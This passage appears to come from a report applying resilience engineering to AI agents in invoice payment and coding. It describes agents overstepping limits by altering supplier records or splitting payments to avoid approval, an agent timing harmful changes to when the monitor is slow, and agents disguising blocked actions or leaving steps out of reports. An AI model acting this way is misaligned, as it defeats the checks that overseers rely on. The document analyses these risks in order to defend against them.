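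Slater and Kunzler also estimate that contract checking fails about 8% of the time in ideal conditions, 26.1% under stress and 12% under stress with extra safeguards. They calculated these figures from probabilities they assigned to each function, so the figures illustrate the approach and aren't evidence about real law firms. Importantly, the stressed scenario combines tight deadlines, tired reviewers and a less reliable model, and separate averages for each function would miss that combination.

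Observed output is also limited to the conditions someone observed. Metadata can represent alternatives, but the analyst has to write them in advance. In the preprint version of Hill and Slater's paper, a function carries out Plan A if at least 70 units of material are available and Plan B otherwise. An agent short of material might find a Plan C that isn't in the model. To anticipate that, the analyst needs to know that the performer looks for new ways to do the task.

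### A decision procedure and two invoice agents

I think the best approach is to describe functions by their output, as Slater recommends, but to record the performer wherever it affects what the analyst should test. Splitting then helps with agents that have to pass through fixed steps. In practice:

1. Name the function by its result, and list every action the harness permits, including those the task shouldn't need.
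2. If the agent can only return a result, keep the technological label and replace the default with measured variation.
3. If the agent can choose between actions, give the steps it cannot avoid their own functions. Describe the rest as one improvising function, using both normal runs and runs with obstacles.
4. Record the model version, and link all functions that use the same model.
5. When the model changes, measure again before relying on the old description.

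For example, an agent might receive an invoice and return the supplier, date, amount and account number, with the harness permitting nothing else. Step 2 applies, so the analyst labels the function technological and measures how often each field is wrong. The tests should include invoices with a missing field, because the agent might fill the gap with a plausible value instead of leaving it blank. That would be a kind of adjustment, but it would affect only the output, where later functions can check for it.

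A second agent has the goal of getting an invoice paid and may choose among email, the supplier records and two payment systems. Step 3 applies. The bank's check that the account number matches the supplier record and a manager's approval of payments over €5,000 are fixed steps. Everything else belongs to an improvising function, "to get the invoice paid".

The analyst then tests that function with obstacles, such as a rejected account number. The agent might ask a member of staff, which is what the company wants, or it might find a different number in an old email, change the supplier record and pay again. The bank's check would then pass, because it relies on the record that the agent changed. If the manager was away, the agent might split a €9,000 invoice into two payments that need no approval. The analyst should add both the changed record and the split payment to the model as outputs.

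In the Visualiser, the analyst can leave the type undefined and record all of this in the function's description. If the analyst sets a type to use the program's variability options, "human" is the better placeholder for the improvising function because its default variability is closer to the agent's. Either way, the description should state that a model performs the function and give the model's version. The next table shows what can go wrong if an analyst relies on the usual assumptions about a label.

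| Label and its assumptions | Mistake with the extracting agent | Mistake with the paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Technological, default unchanged | Assumes stable precision and plans no check of the amounts | Expects a rejected payment to end in an error message, and overlooks changes to supplier records |
| Human | Accepts a second copy of the model as an independent check | Trusts the agent to be wary of a new account number, as an accountable clerk might be |
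| Organisational | Expects errors to change only when policy does, and samples the output once a year | Expects every invoice to take the same route until someone changes the procedure |

Overriding the technological default would not be enough for the paying agent, because the analyst might record that 4% of payments are late or wrong and plan for an occasional error. If most of those errors follow a rejected account number, there could be dozens of altered records on a day when the bank rejects 200 numbers. The opposite mistake, treating the extracting agent as an improviser, is less dangerous, but the analyst would waste time looking for workarounds that the harness doesn't allow.

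## Building and reading a FRAM model that contains an agent

After describing an agent as a function, an analyst connects it to the people and software around it. Carlucci and colleagues did this for a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. They wanted to know whether people could lose control of changes to the company's code even if every control worked as designed.

### Six functions and their couplings

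The model has four foreground functions. A developer gives the agent a task, and the agent writes and runs code. The developer submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change that needs approval before it joins the shared codebase. Automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer check the pull request, and the company merges and deploys it if it passes. Meanwhile, a monitoring model and human analysts examine the records of the agent's sessions. Two background functions provide the infrastructure and set the policies.

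| Function | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| To develop software using an AI agent | Agent's code and explanation; coding standards; security training | Task prompt; approvals during the session; pull request |
| To generate and execute code changes | Task prompt; codebase; approvals; system prompt; permissions and sandbox settings; computing, file and network access | Code with an explanation; session logs |
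| To integrate changes into the codebase | Pull request; review requirements and test settings; monitor's risk score | Deployed code; updated codebase |
| To monitor and oversee agent activity | Session logs; deployed code; alert thresholds; escalation criteria; logging infrastructure | Risk score |
| To provide infrastructure | Nothing specified | Computing, file and network access; logging infrastructure |
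| To set and maintain policies | Nothing specified | System prompt; permissions and sandbox settings; review requirements; alert thresholds; escalation criteria; coding standards; security training |

Hollnagel's handbook, *A brief Guide on how to use the FRAM* (2018), suggests starting the search for resonance with functions that have many couplings. Other functions in this model have as many couplings as integration, but integration deserves particular attention because it is the only one where the developer's endorsement, the agent's code, the company's policies and the monitor's score all feed into the decision to accept or reject a change.

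The developer's and agent's functions in the table could never start if each function had to wait for everything it needs. The developer's only input is the agent's code, but the agent can't write code until the developer sends a task prompt. Carlucci and colleagues left out many aspects to keep the model small, evidently including a request for new work. An analyst could split the developer's function into "to write the task" and "to check and submit the change". This would also separate a vague prompt from a careless check, which have different effects.

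The other loop is between integration and monitoring. Integration receives the risk score as a control, and monitoring receives the deployed code as an input. If the model were taken literally, each function would wait for the other, but in practice the merge goes ahead without the score.

### How the agent's output varies

The agent's code can be correct, or it can contain a security flaw that looks like a reasonable design choice. Its explanation can be accurate or misleading, and Carlucci and colleagues stress that it can mislead without any deception by the agent. For example, the agent may wrongly judge a security check redundant, remove it, and give redundancy as the reason. The session logs can also vary in completeness, depending on their settings.

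On Hollnagel's precision scale, an imprecise output slows the next function, but only if someone notices the problem. A reviewer may spend no extra time on a flawed change that has a convincing explanation, so an analyst who looks for delays as a sign of imprecision would miss the flaw.

Timing has a similar complication. The agent usually delivers quickly, which counts as on time. But Carlucci and colleagues argue that very fast output makes developers and reviewers feel less need to check it. If they are right, output that arrives on time can still make the next function less precise.

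The other foreground functions vary too. Developers may write detailed or terse prompts and approve the agent's actions carefully or by reflex. Automated tests are stable but catch only the problems their designers anticipated. The monitor can miss suspicious behaviour, raise false alarms, or deliver its score late.

### One change, with invented times

The task and times in the following instantiation are invented. A developer asks the agent to speed up a page that lists customers' orders. The agent removes a permission check that it judges to be a duplicate, and explains why.

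| Time | Event | In time for the next function? |
|---|---|---|
| 13:35 | The developer sends the task prompt | Yes |
| 14:00 | The agent finishes the code, explanation and logs | Yes |
| 14:05 | The developer submits the pull request | Yes |
| 14:12 | The reviewer approves the change and the company deploys it | Yes |
| 14:30 | The monitor returns a high risk score | No |

The monitor's score arrived at 14:30, 18 minutes after the reviewer needed it at 14:12, even though every function did its job. The tests passed, the reviewer read the change, and the monitor took 30 minutes, the review delay that Carlucci and colleagues cite from OpenAI's account of its own monitoring. The score was on time by the monitor's standard, but in FRAM an output is late if it arrives after the next function needs it.

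In this instantiation, the coupling between the score and the merge did not occur. If the reviewer had been in a meeting and approved the change at 14:40, the score would have arrived first and could have influenced the decision. The same model therefore covers both cases, whether or not the monitor protects the codebase.

The model also has no function that responds to a late score by investigating the alert or reversing the change, because the score goes only to integration. An analyst should add one, because the 18 minutes measure only how late the score was. Customers' orders stay exposed until someone restores the permission check, which might take another ten minutes or not happen until Monday.

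One remedy is to make the score a precondition of merging, which would delay this change by 18 minutes. The monitor would also have to examine the proposed change instead of the deployed code; otherwise, each function would wait for the other. A company might accept the delay for changes to access rules but merge spelling corrections immediately.

### Controls that loosen together

To find resonance patterns, Carlucci and colleagues asked what would happen if several functions all delivered merely acceptable output at the same time. This could happen through the company's policies, which affect the developer, the agent, the reviewers and the monitor at once. Over some months, managers grant exceptions to permissions, analysts remove alert rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the number of pull requests grows. Each decision is sensible, but they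 all respond to the same pressures and reduce the margin of control, which is a form of drift.

The combined effect can be much larger than any single change. Suppose a flawed change has to pass three independent checks, and each misses 10% of such changes. All three miss 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If each check loosens until it misses 20%, all three miss 0.2³, or 8 in 1,000, so doubling each check's miss rate makes a flawed change eight times as likely to get through.

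The agent produces more changes than reviewers and analysts have time to examine, and its record of mostly good work makes looser rules seem safe. Human programmers could produce the same pattern, for example if a company doubled its programming staff without adding reviewers. But hiring them would take longer than starting more agent sessions.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Output approached the target after ten months. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment.

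However, the rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat. Perhaps the lost scrutiny had not been catching much, or automated review made up for it. There may also be security flaws that nobody has found yet, which these rates would not reflect. The target created part of the pressure, and it could have strained reviewers even without AI.

Loosening is also not inevitable. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests without review fell steadily during the study period, though it remained higher than the share for people's. In projects that merged some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. This difference suggests that reviewers chose what to review according to risk.

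The six-function model can't explain why controls would loosen in one company and tighten in another. Carlucci and colleagues move policy-setting to the foreground to account for this pattern, but their table still gives it no inputs. Under Hollnagel's rules, a foreground function needs at least one input, and the obvious candidates are the monitor's record of false alarms and the reviewers' backlog. Adding them would complete a feedback loop in which false alarms lead to higher alert thresholds, which then affect what the monitor catches.

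### A new model under old controls

The second pattern is the model swap discontinuity mentioned above, in which the controls still suit the previous model. It takes a day instead of months and can happen when a company gives staff a new model before it has finished testing that model or updated the monitor.

This happens because every session runs on the same model. The closest human equivalent would be replacing a whole department with contractors over a weekend, which companies rarely do.

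In the six-function FRAM model, this change has no source unless the analyst adds the function "to supply the model", as recommended above. Updated alert thresholds could then be a precondition for releasing the new model to staff.

The data from He and colleagues cover three major model releases, and the gain in output for AI users was not clearly larger after any of them. This is weak evidence against a sudden jump, because the records don't show when each developer switched models. The evidence also covers only how much developers produced. A new model could produce the same number of changes with different mistakes, which the old thresholds might miss.

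### Agent-written code as the standard

The couplings carry the agent's code to the developer, then through integration into the codebase, which the agent reads as context for its next task. Over time, more of the tests, documentation and examples that people and machines use to judge new code come from the agent.

An agent might habitually treat an empty reply from the access-control service as permission to proceed, and write a test that expects this behaviour. When a programmer changes the code months later to refuse access on an empty reply, the test fails. The failure makes the correct change look like a bug, and an agent asked to make the tests pass might undo it.

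This loop occurs because the agent makes systematic errors that recur across sessions and uses existing code as a guide. Human programmers also copy old code, and one influential engineer's bad habit can become house style. In a large team, though, other people have different habits and somebody may object, so the loop is stronger when one performer writes most of the code.

That condition already holds at some companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored rose from almost zero to about 90%, while the codebase grew from roughly 4 million to 6.5 million lines. Productivity barely rose in old parts of the codebase and rose mostly in newer ones,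 so an analyst might look for the loop there first.

These figures show that the conditions for the loop exist, but not that errors spread through it. To find out, a researcher could plant a harmless but distinctive mistake in one part of a test codebase, let agents work there for many sessions, and count how often the mistake turns up elsewhere. A second codebase without the planted mistake would show how often agents make the same mistake on their own.

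### Reviewers anchored by the explanation

The reviewer receives the agent's code and explanation together. Carlucci and colleagues argue that a reviewer who reads the explanation first will check whether the code matches it, instead of judging independently whether the code is right. They expect this even of careful reviewers with plenty of time. In the orders page example, a reviewer might confirm that the agent had removed a check it described as a duplicate, without asking whether the check really was one.

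Anchoring, the tendency for early information to pull later judgements towards it, can occur without an AI author. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) reports an experiment in which seeing a made-up score for how comprehensible some code was shifted participants' own ratings by about 1.3 standard deviations, a very large effect. But *First Come First Served* (2022) reports a code-review experiment in which a comment about one type of defect did not make reviewers overlook other types. A human programmer's explanation could therefore anchor a reviewer too, though it is hard to say how much.

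The agent adds a fluent explanation to every change, whether or not the change is sound, while a hesitant programmer might write "not sure about this part" or look uncomfortable when asked. Reviewers may also ask fewer questions about an agent's code. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), feedback aimed at understanding the code made up 31% of reviewers' comments on human-written code and 17% of their comments on agents' code. Either the explanations had already answered the reviewers' questions, or the reviewers thought there was nobody to ask.

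In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between pairs of security fixes, all written by language models. Participants favoured fixes that made clear how they removed the vulnerability. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one fix and an AI the other. Most participants ignored the label, but some switched to the supposedly human fix.

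Suspicion of AI might counteract anchoring. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, of whom 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% would block approval of AI-written changes, compared with 19.4% for human ones. These are self-reports, and people may be less cautious in practice when they are busy. The paper also describes an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling code as human or AI had no detectable effect on acceptance, while more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect changes.

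*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found clear mismatches between the description and the code in 406 of 23,247 agent-written pull requests (1.7%). The most common mismatch was a description of changes that the agent had not made. Projects accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others, which suggests that reviewers were catching the problem.

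However, that average is misleading because GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 mismatches, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. For the other four agents combined, the published figures imply that projects accepted about 62% of mismatched pull requests and 82% of their other pull requests. Some of the accepted mismatches may have been harmless, such as a description that left out a minor edit.

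An AI reviewer may not restore the independence that the explanation removes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews redirected the developers' attention and increased the number of minor problems they found, but not the number of serious ones.

None of these studies isolates the effect that Carlucci and colleagues propose. Isolating it would take an experiment in which reviewers examined the same flawed change with the explanation before the code, after it, or not at all. If reviewers who read the explanation first missed more flaws, a company could hide it until the reviewer had formed a view.

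### What observation would add

FRAM is meant to describe work-as-done, but Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a model built from public documents describes work-as-imagined. They also used a language model to help identify couplings and suggest candidate patterns, and they warn that this may have skewed which patterns they considered. They discarded two patterns. One, in which an agent leaked information through the side effects of ordinary work, proved unrealistic under the controls they had assumed. The other was ordinary software quality management. The remaining four are hypotheses, and a language model is probably better at suggesting familiar problems, such as over-reliance on automation, than unusual local habits that make one team's work risky.

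The human reviewer may be the most outdated part of the model. Bodkin and colleagues describe leading AI companies as moving away from human code review. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and the creator of Anthropic's coding agent, who said automated reviews are now standard there and people step in by exception. A few statements by staff don't establish what a whole company does. But if no person reads most changes, the fourth pattern depends on whether an explanation can sway an AI reviewer, and errors that the reviewer shares with the agent matter more.

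Monitoring can also differ from its description. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), discusses a case at Anthropic where unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

Hollnagel recommends interviewing the people who do the work, at their workplace if possible, and watching them do it. He also suggests showing the model to people who know the activity but didn't help build it. His sample questions, such as what signals that work can begin and how time pressure affects it, are easy to adapt to code review. The agent's own account is less reliable because agents often leave unusual steps out of their reports, so the analyst has to use session logs and repeated runs instead of an interview.

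Company records already contain some of the answers. For each change, an analyst could check whether the score arrived after approval. If that happened for 2% of changes, the 18-minute gap is a rare accident, but if it happened for 90%, the monitor is in effect a tool for investigating changes after approval, whatever the diagram shows. Records of who relaxed an alert threshold, and what had happened that week, would test the first pattern.

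All four patterns describe harm, but FRAM is equally concerned with success, and observation would probably also reveal adjustments that keep the system safe. Real reviewers may hold back a risky change until the score arrives, or message a colleague who knows that part of the code. Rahman and colleagues' respondents gave more priority to running AI-written changes themselves, and more often chose to rewrite part of the logic to check it. A company that pressed reviewers to approve faster could remove these habits without knowing it relied on them.

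### An agent that works against its overseers

FRAM assumes that performers do their best under imperfect conditions. In Hollnagel's words, people do things "with the intention of bringing about an acceptable outcome". Carlucci and colleagues keep this assumption. None of their patterns requires an agent to have a strategy, and they exclude from the method's scope an agent that adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring. A programmer who deliberately sabotaged the code would also be outside its scope.

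The assumption matters because resonance depends on variations that coincide without anyone arranging it. Suppose one change in 100 contains a serious flaw, and the monitor's score arrives too late for one change in ten. If the two are unrelated, both occur in one change in 1,000. An agent that could tell when the monitor was slow could raise that rate to one in 100 by saving all its harmful changes for those moments. The functions and their average variability would stay the same, but the analyst's estimate would be a tenth of the true rate. The diagram would still help show where such an agent might cause harm.

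Ordinary workarounds are consistent with the assumption, since an agent that uses an unapproved backup is still trying to finish its task. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview that disguised a blocked action is harder to classify. It was apparently still trying to do what the user wanted, but it also adapted its behaviour to get past a check, so a FRAM analysis could not treat that behaviour as everyday variability.

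An analyst can partly test FRAM's assumption by running the same tasks twice, once with evidence in the agent's context that monitoring is on and once with evidence that it is off. If harmful changes are more frequent when monitoring appears to be off, the assumption is unsafe for that agent. Finding no such increase is weaker evidence than finding one, because an agent that recognised the test could behave well until it was over. Bodkin and colleagues describe a complementary proposal called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to subvert the company's research and checks whether the oversight systems detect it. This tests the controls even if the agent normally behaves well.

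## Judging whether an agent adds adaptive capacity

A FRAM model shows how variations combine under conditions the analyst has thought of. Resilience engineers also want to know how an organisation would cope with something nobody thought of, and whether using an agent improves or weakens this ability, which they call adaptive capacity. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, defines it as the potential to adjust patterns of activity to handle future changes in events, opportunities and disruptions. Because it is a potential, an organisation has or lacks it before anything goes wrong.

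One successful workaround is weak evidence of adaptive capacity. In *Resilience in Action*, the software engineer Will Gallego gives the example of someone who departs from the written procedure during an outage. The departure is an adaptation, and the adaptive capacity is whatever made it possible, such as experience and colleagues with time to check the plan. By the same reasoning, an agent that finds another way to get a sales figure has adapted, but the company may be no better prepared for the next surprise.

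According to Woods, people can have adaptive capacity while they follow a plan, provided they can still recognise when the plan no longer fits.

### Graceful extensibility

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility, also from 2018, assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Woods derives ten statements from these assumptions about units that adapt, which can be people, teams, machines or whole organisations. Every unit has a limited range of adaptive behaviour, and events eventually push it towards the edge of that range. At the edge it risks saturation, which means having no responses left. Units behave differently near saturation than when they have plenty in reserve.

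No unit's range covers every situation, so each unit depends on its neighbours. A neighbour can extend a unit's range by lending it people, time or equipment, or reduce that range by making extra demands. Each unit also has only a local view, so it has to keep correcting its estimate of how much capacity it and its neighbours have left.

The theory distinguishes extensibility from robustness, which is the ability to handle foreseen disturbances. A hospital with ten spare beds is robust to a moderately bad road accident. After a much worse one, it needs to stretch, for instance by turning a day clinic into a ward and calling staff back from leave. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) cites emergency rooms after mass-casualty events as an extreme case of this stretching. A brittle system's performance drops quickly or collapses once events pass its boundary.

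A script that retries a request after a timeout is robust to timeouts. An agent can also find a way around a fault that its developers never considered, so it can handle situations that the software it replaces could not. But the agent's capacity is limited by its budget, its permissions, its context window and the problems it can solve. Its behaviour can also change near these limits, as when the harness compacts a long session and the summary omits the restrictions on the agent's authority. An analyst therefore can't infer how an agent will behave close to saturation from a good score on ordinary tasks.

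The theory is more useful for deciding what to look for than for measuring it. It has no scale for a unit's range, and a claim such as "every unit has limits" is hard to dispute or test.

### How automation can hide a growing problem

Decompensation is a pattern of failure in two phases. In the first, an automatic loop counteracts a growing disturbance, so the results look normal. In the second, the loop can no longer compensate and performance collapses. People then take over late, with little margin left and often without knowing how things got so bad.

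In an invented example, an agent keeps a website fast by adding servers. A fault in the website's code means that it needs two more servers every hour, and the company has 20 spare. Customers notice nothing for ten hours, and then the site fails. If the operators need three hours to find and fix the fault, they have to hear about it by the end of hour seven, when the agent is using 14 of the spare servers. In general, the agent should alert them when the number in use reaches

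u = C − rL

where *C* is the number of spare servers, *r* is the number of extra servers the site needs each hour, and *L* is the number of hours the operators need. Here that gives 20 − 2 × 3 = 14. If the fault required five more servers an hour, the threshold would fall to 20 − 5 × 3 = 5, so the agent would have to raise the alarm after one hour. A fixed alarm at 80% of capacity, or 16 servers, would come too late in both cases. It would leave the operators two hours in the first case and 48 minutes in the second. The agent has to track how fast its margin is shrinking as well as how much is left.

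Ordinary software that adds servers automatically would hide the same fault. An agent can hide more kinds of problems, because when there are no more servers to add, it might delete old logs or switch off a feature that few customers use. Each step keeps the system running longer but also removes a symptom that somebody might have investigated.

People also hide problems. Woods proposes a "fluency law" that well-adapted work looks easy and so hides how difficult it was. Gallego describes an engineer who answers customers' requests so quickly that nobody notices the gap until the engineer goes on leave. An engineer can tell a manager that requests are increasing. Agents can report trouble too, but they often leave unusual steps out of their final reports.

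### Four questions to ask of an agent

Hollnagel (2020) lists four potentials that help an organisation keep functioning: to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. EUROCONTROL's *The Systemic Potentials Management* (2021) describes a tool that turns them into sets of questions, which managers ask repeatedly while they introduce a change. Introducing an agent is one such change, but the questions need rewording because Hollnagel's potentials describe organisations rather than agents.

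| Potential | Hollnagel's meaning | Question about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Respond to threats and opportunities | Does it do something useful about a fault that nobody prepared it for? |
| Monitor | Follow what happens outside and inside the organisation | Does it detect that its data, its tools or its own work has gone wrong? |
| Learn | Learn from what goes well and what goes wrong | Does today's surprise improve how it works next week? |
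| Anticipate | Foresee the effects of actions and long-term changes in demands and resources | Does it hold back now to avoid a shortage later? |

Woods gives a similar list but has "to synchronize" in place of monitoring, which means adjusting how people in different roles coordinate so that they keep pace with events and don't work against each other. The difference matters for agents because one could do well on all four questions in the table and still disrupt everyone else's work.

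Agents do best at responding. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents recovered from most temporary tool faults that produced an error message, though the faults were only partly a surprise because the prompt had warned that tools might fail. Anthropic's coding scenarios are closer to software incident response, in which engineers must find out why a live service has failed and restore it. In these scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely than its predecessor to find the real cause of a failure when the user's explanation was wrong. A response can also make matters worse, as when Amazon's agent Kiro took down a cloud service while it was supposed to be fixing a bug.

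The evidence on monitoring is less encouraging. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' study recovered much less often when a tool returned plausible but wrong data than when it returned an error. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic reviewed, its models dismissed or misread evidence that they were working on the real internet. In both cases the agents continued a task that no longer matched the situation.

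### Human groups and agents sharing an orchard

An experiment with a simulated orchard provides evidence on learning and anticipating. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) compared groups of people with groups of agents built on GPT-4. The players harvest apples from six trees, which hold up to 64 apples in total. How fast apples grow back depends on how many remain on the tree, and a tree disappears for good if someone picks its last apple. Each player does best in the short run by picking as much as possible, but the group does best if everyone holds back.

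The researchers added two kinds of disruption. A software player harvested greedily throughout every game, and sudden shocks removed apples at random, except from trees with only one left. They varied the number of shocks from one to three and the chance of losing each apple from 30% to 70%, which made nine scenarios. In the harshest scenario, a single shock to a full orchard would remove about 45 apples.

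Every group played the scenarios in order of difficulty, so both people and agents could learn as they went. After each scenario, the agents answered 20 questions about what had happened, and the software saved the useful answers as memories for the next one. Half the groups could communicate. People spoke in ten-second messages, and agents wrote up to 50 words at a time.

The resilience score compares a group's results with a baseline that has no disruptions. For each indicator *k*, it is

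ρₖ = (d + F·f + R·r) / (d + f + r)

Here *d* is the time before the disruption, *f* is the time from the disruption to the worst point, and *r* is the time from the worst point to the end. *F* and *R* are the average ratios of the indicator to its baseline during the decline and the recovery. (*F* and *R* appear as integrals in the paper, but they must be averages for a group that matches the baseline to score 1, as intended.) Suppose the disruption comes at step 100 of 250, the worst point is at step 150, and the group averages 60% of the baseline during the decline and 80% during the recovery. Its score is (100 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.8 × 100) / 250 = 0.84.

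The four indicators are the apples available, the trees left standing, how equally the players share the harvest, and how long they wait between apples. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, which gives extra weight to the lowest. A group with three indicators at 1 and one at 0.25 would score 0.57, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.81.

People scored higher than agents across the scenarios, and their scores stayed high as the shocks grew worse, whether or not they could communicate. When agents couldn't communicate, their scores fell sharply with each increase in difficulty. When they could, their scores held up in several intermediate scenarios but dropped when shocks were both frequent and severe. Agents and people shared the harvest about equally and picked apples at similar rates. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think the difference arose because people left the last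 apple on a tree and agents tended to take it.

The agents usually emptied the orchard before step 250, so only people played a longer version with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth. The groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in every scenario. In the long games, the number of apples dropped to about a quarter of capacity, while around 60% of the trees survived.

These agents anticipated poorly, since they used up a resource they would soon need. They also learned poorly, since their results fell even when they had memories from earlier scenarios. People asked more questions, while agents used a larger share of their messages to describe what they planned to do. Neither group often coordinated by proposing a joint strategy or making an agreement.

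All four kinds of group had the same baseline, so a group that harvested sparingly in calm conditions would score higher even if it handled shocks no better. The agents' steep decline as conditions worsened is therefore stronger evidence of poor adaptation than their lower average. People saw the orchard on a screen, while the agents received a written description of it, which may have put the agents at a disadvantage in a spatial game.

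Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the weaknesses may extend to other agents that rely on planning, reflection and memory. But they tested only GPT-4, a model from 2023, and the models of 2026 are far more capable, so repeating the study with a current model could give quite different results. Mixed groups of people and agents would also be worth testing, because a company that introduces an agent needs to know whether its staff cope better with it than without it.

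### Does improvising make a workflow resilient?

*Agency is the New Resilience*, an essay from GitHub Next, a research group at the software company GitHub, makes the case for agents. It accepts that nobody can predict which route an agent will take, but argues that the route varies in response to unpredictable surroundings while the destination stays the same. If data is missing in one place, the agent looks elsewhere, and if a service doesn't respond, it switches to another.

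GitHub Next describes three ways agents recover. If a service rejects a request because its format has changed, the agent can use the error message to rewrite the request. If a file has moved, the agent can search for the new location. If an operation returns an error that contains the needed information, the agent can use that information and continue. Developers can help by writing detailed error messages, giving files clear identifiers and reporting partial successes.

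The essay gives a reasonable account of why agents are useful, and Zhu and colleagues' results support part of it. But it offers examples and no measurements, and its claim that agents reliably reach the goal is too strong. Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agent solved many tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. The recovery methods can also go wrong. The third method recommends treating a failure as a success when the response really does contain the answer, but the agent in Jha and colleagues' experiment treated a failure as a success and analysed a web page as if it were data.

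David Woods starts from cases in which the agent misreads its situation. His *Risks Out-of-Control* (2025) takes up Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which can't detect whether their model of the world matches the actual world. When the model is wrong, such a machine does harm by taking actions that would be right if the model were correct. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) argues that this danger grows as organisations deploy increasingly autonomous systems.

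Language-model agents are sometimes literal-minded, taking steps that suit a situation other than the one they are in. When GPT-5.6 shut down the wrong virtual machines, each step would have made sense if they had been the right ones. But agents also sometimes correct a mistaken understanding of the situation, as when one rejects a user's wrong diagnosis and finds the real fault. The stronger sceptical claims are therefore out of date, including Woods's 2018 claim that catching literal-minded breakdowns is "a fundamentally human capability" and Gallego's 2024 statement to engineers that generative AI "can't adapt". Since agents' behaviour varies, an analyst can measure how often they are literal-minded, for example by changing the situation partway through a task and counting how often the agent changes course.

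Woods's other argument is that modern systems consist of many interdependent layers, so most of the difficulty lies in coordination. This would still hold even if agents became very good at reading situations. Woods cites the outage at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025, when a breakdown in one layer cut off critical services for many organisations that seemed unrelated. The outage is evidence about interdependent infrastructure, but it doesn't show that agents coordinate badly.

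Sensible individual responses can add up to a bad result. Suppose 200 agents each send five requests a minute to a data service, and the service fails. Each agent switches to a backup, as GitHub Next recommends. The backup can handle 300 requests a minute but now receives 1,000, so it fails too, and the staff who were using it for emergencies lose access. If the agents run on the same model, they are more likely to pick the same backup at the same moment. Human staff could also overload a backup, but 200 people would probably not all find it within a minute, and somebody might ask who else was using it.

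The two positions are therefore largely compatible. GitHub Next's examples involve one agent, a clear goal and a fault that the agent can detect. Woods is concerned with hidden faults and with many people and machines acting at once. An agent could make each workflow more likely to finish on a normal day while making the organisation as a whole more brittle.

### What eighteen aviation incidents suggest

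Aviation has decades of experience with machines that act on their own while people supervise them. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a study of cockpit automation, raised the possibility that the problems were breakdowns in coordination between pilots and machines, rather than over-automation or human error. Much later, Rayo and co-authors (2025) re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents in *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*. They traced what the automation did in each case, and how mismatches between the crew, the machines and the actual situation developed and were resolved.

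As Woods summarises the results, automated systems could counteract or overrule the crew's attempts to fix a worsening situation. One system could mask another's fault and, while compensating for it, take the aircraft into an unusual state from which the crew had even more trouble recovering. This closely resembles decompensation. Safety features meant to handle failures sometimes missed them, or raised false alerts that led crews to take the wrong action. Connections between systems could turn an intended backup into a single point of failure.

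Crews often struggled to work out what was wrong, because the cues were ambiguous or too many alerts arrived together. They could be unsure which system had authority over what, and could miss changes in the set-up. Handovers to the crew could be "bumpy, large, and late". Even so, pilots were central to resolving the trouble, mainly by reconfiguring the automation.

Eighteen abnormal cases can't show how often automation helps or hinders in general, since flights on which it prevented a problem don't produce an incident report. Woods's summary also lists almost only hindrances, although the study's title mentions both. The findings are best read as a list of ways things can go wrong.

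Several of them carry over to language-model agents. An agent can compensate for another system's fault without reporting it, and a check that looks independent can fail because it relies on copies of the same model. Woods also notes that people now monitor automation that itself monitors automation, as in Carlucci and colleagues' model of a coding agent.

Engineers fix a cockpit system's logic in advance, so investigators can usually work out why it responded as it did. An agent may approach a task in a way nobody designed, and differently the next time, which makes it harder for an operator to predict. But an agent can do far more than an autopilot to explain its plan in ordinary language, accept a correction and change its approach halfway through. Its explanation may be incomplete, however, and Woods cites research in which explanations from an AI did not improve the joint performance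 of people and machines.

Many agents also face less time pressure than pilots, because they can pause a task with little harm, while a pilot can't stop an aircraft in the air to think. Aviation's findings about tempo therefore apply mainly to agents that run live services, trade or respond to attacks. Its findings about hidden compensation and unclear authority apply much more widely.

### What an agent must do to add capacity

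An agent adds adaptive capacity only if the organisation can cope with more surprise with it than without it; raising output is not enough. The direct test is to rehearse the same surprise with teams of similar skill, some with the agent and some without, and to increase the disturbance until each team fails. Testing the agent alone would miss how it helps and hinders others.

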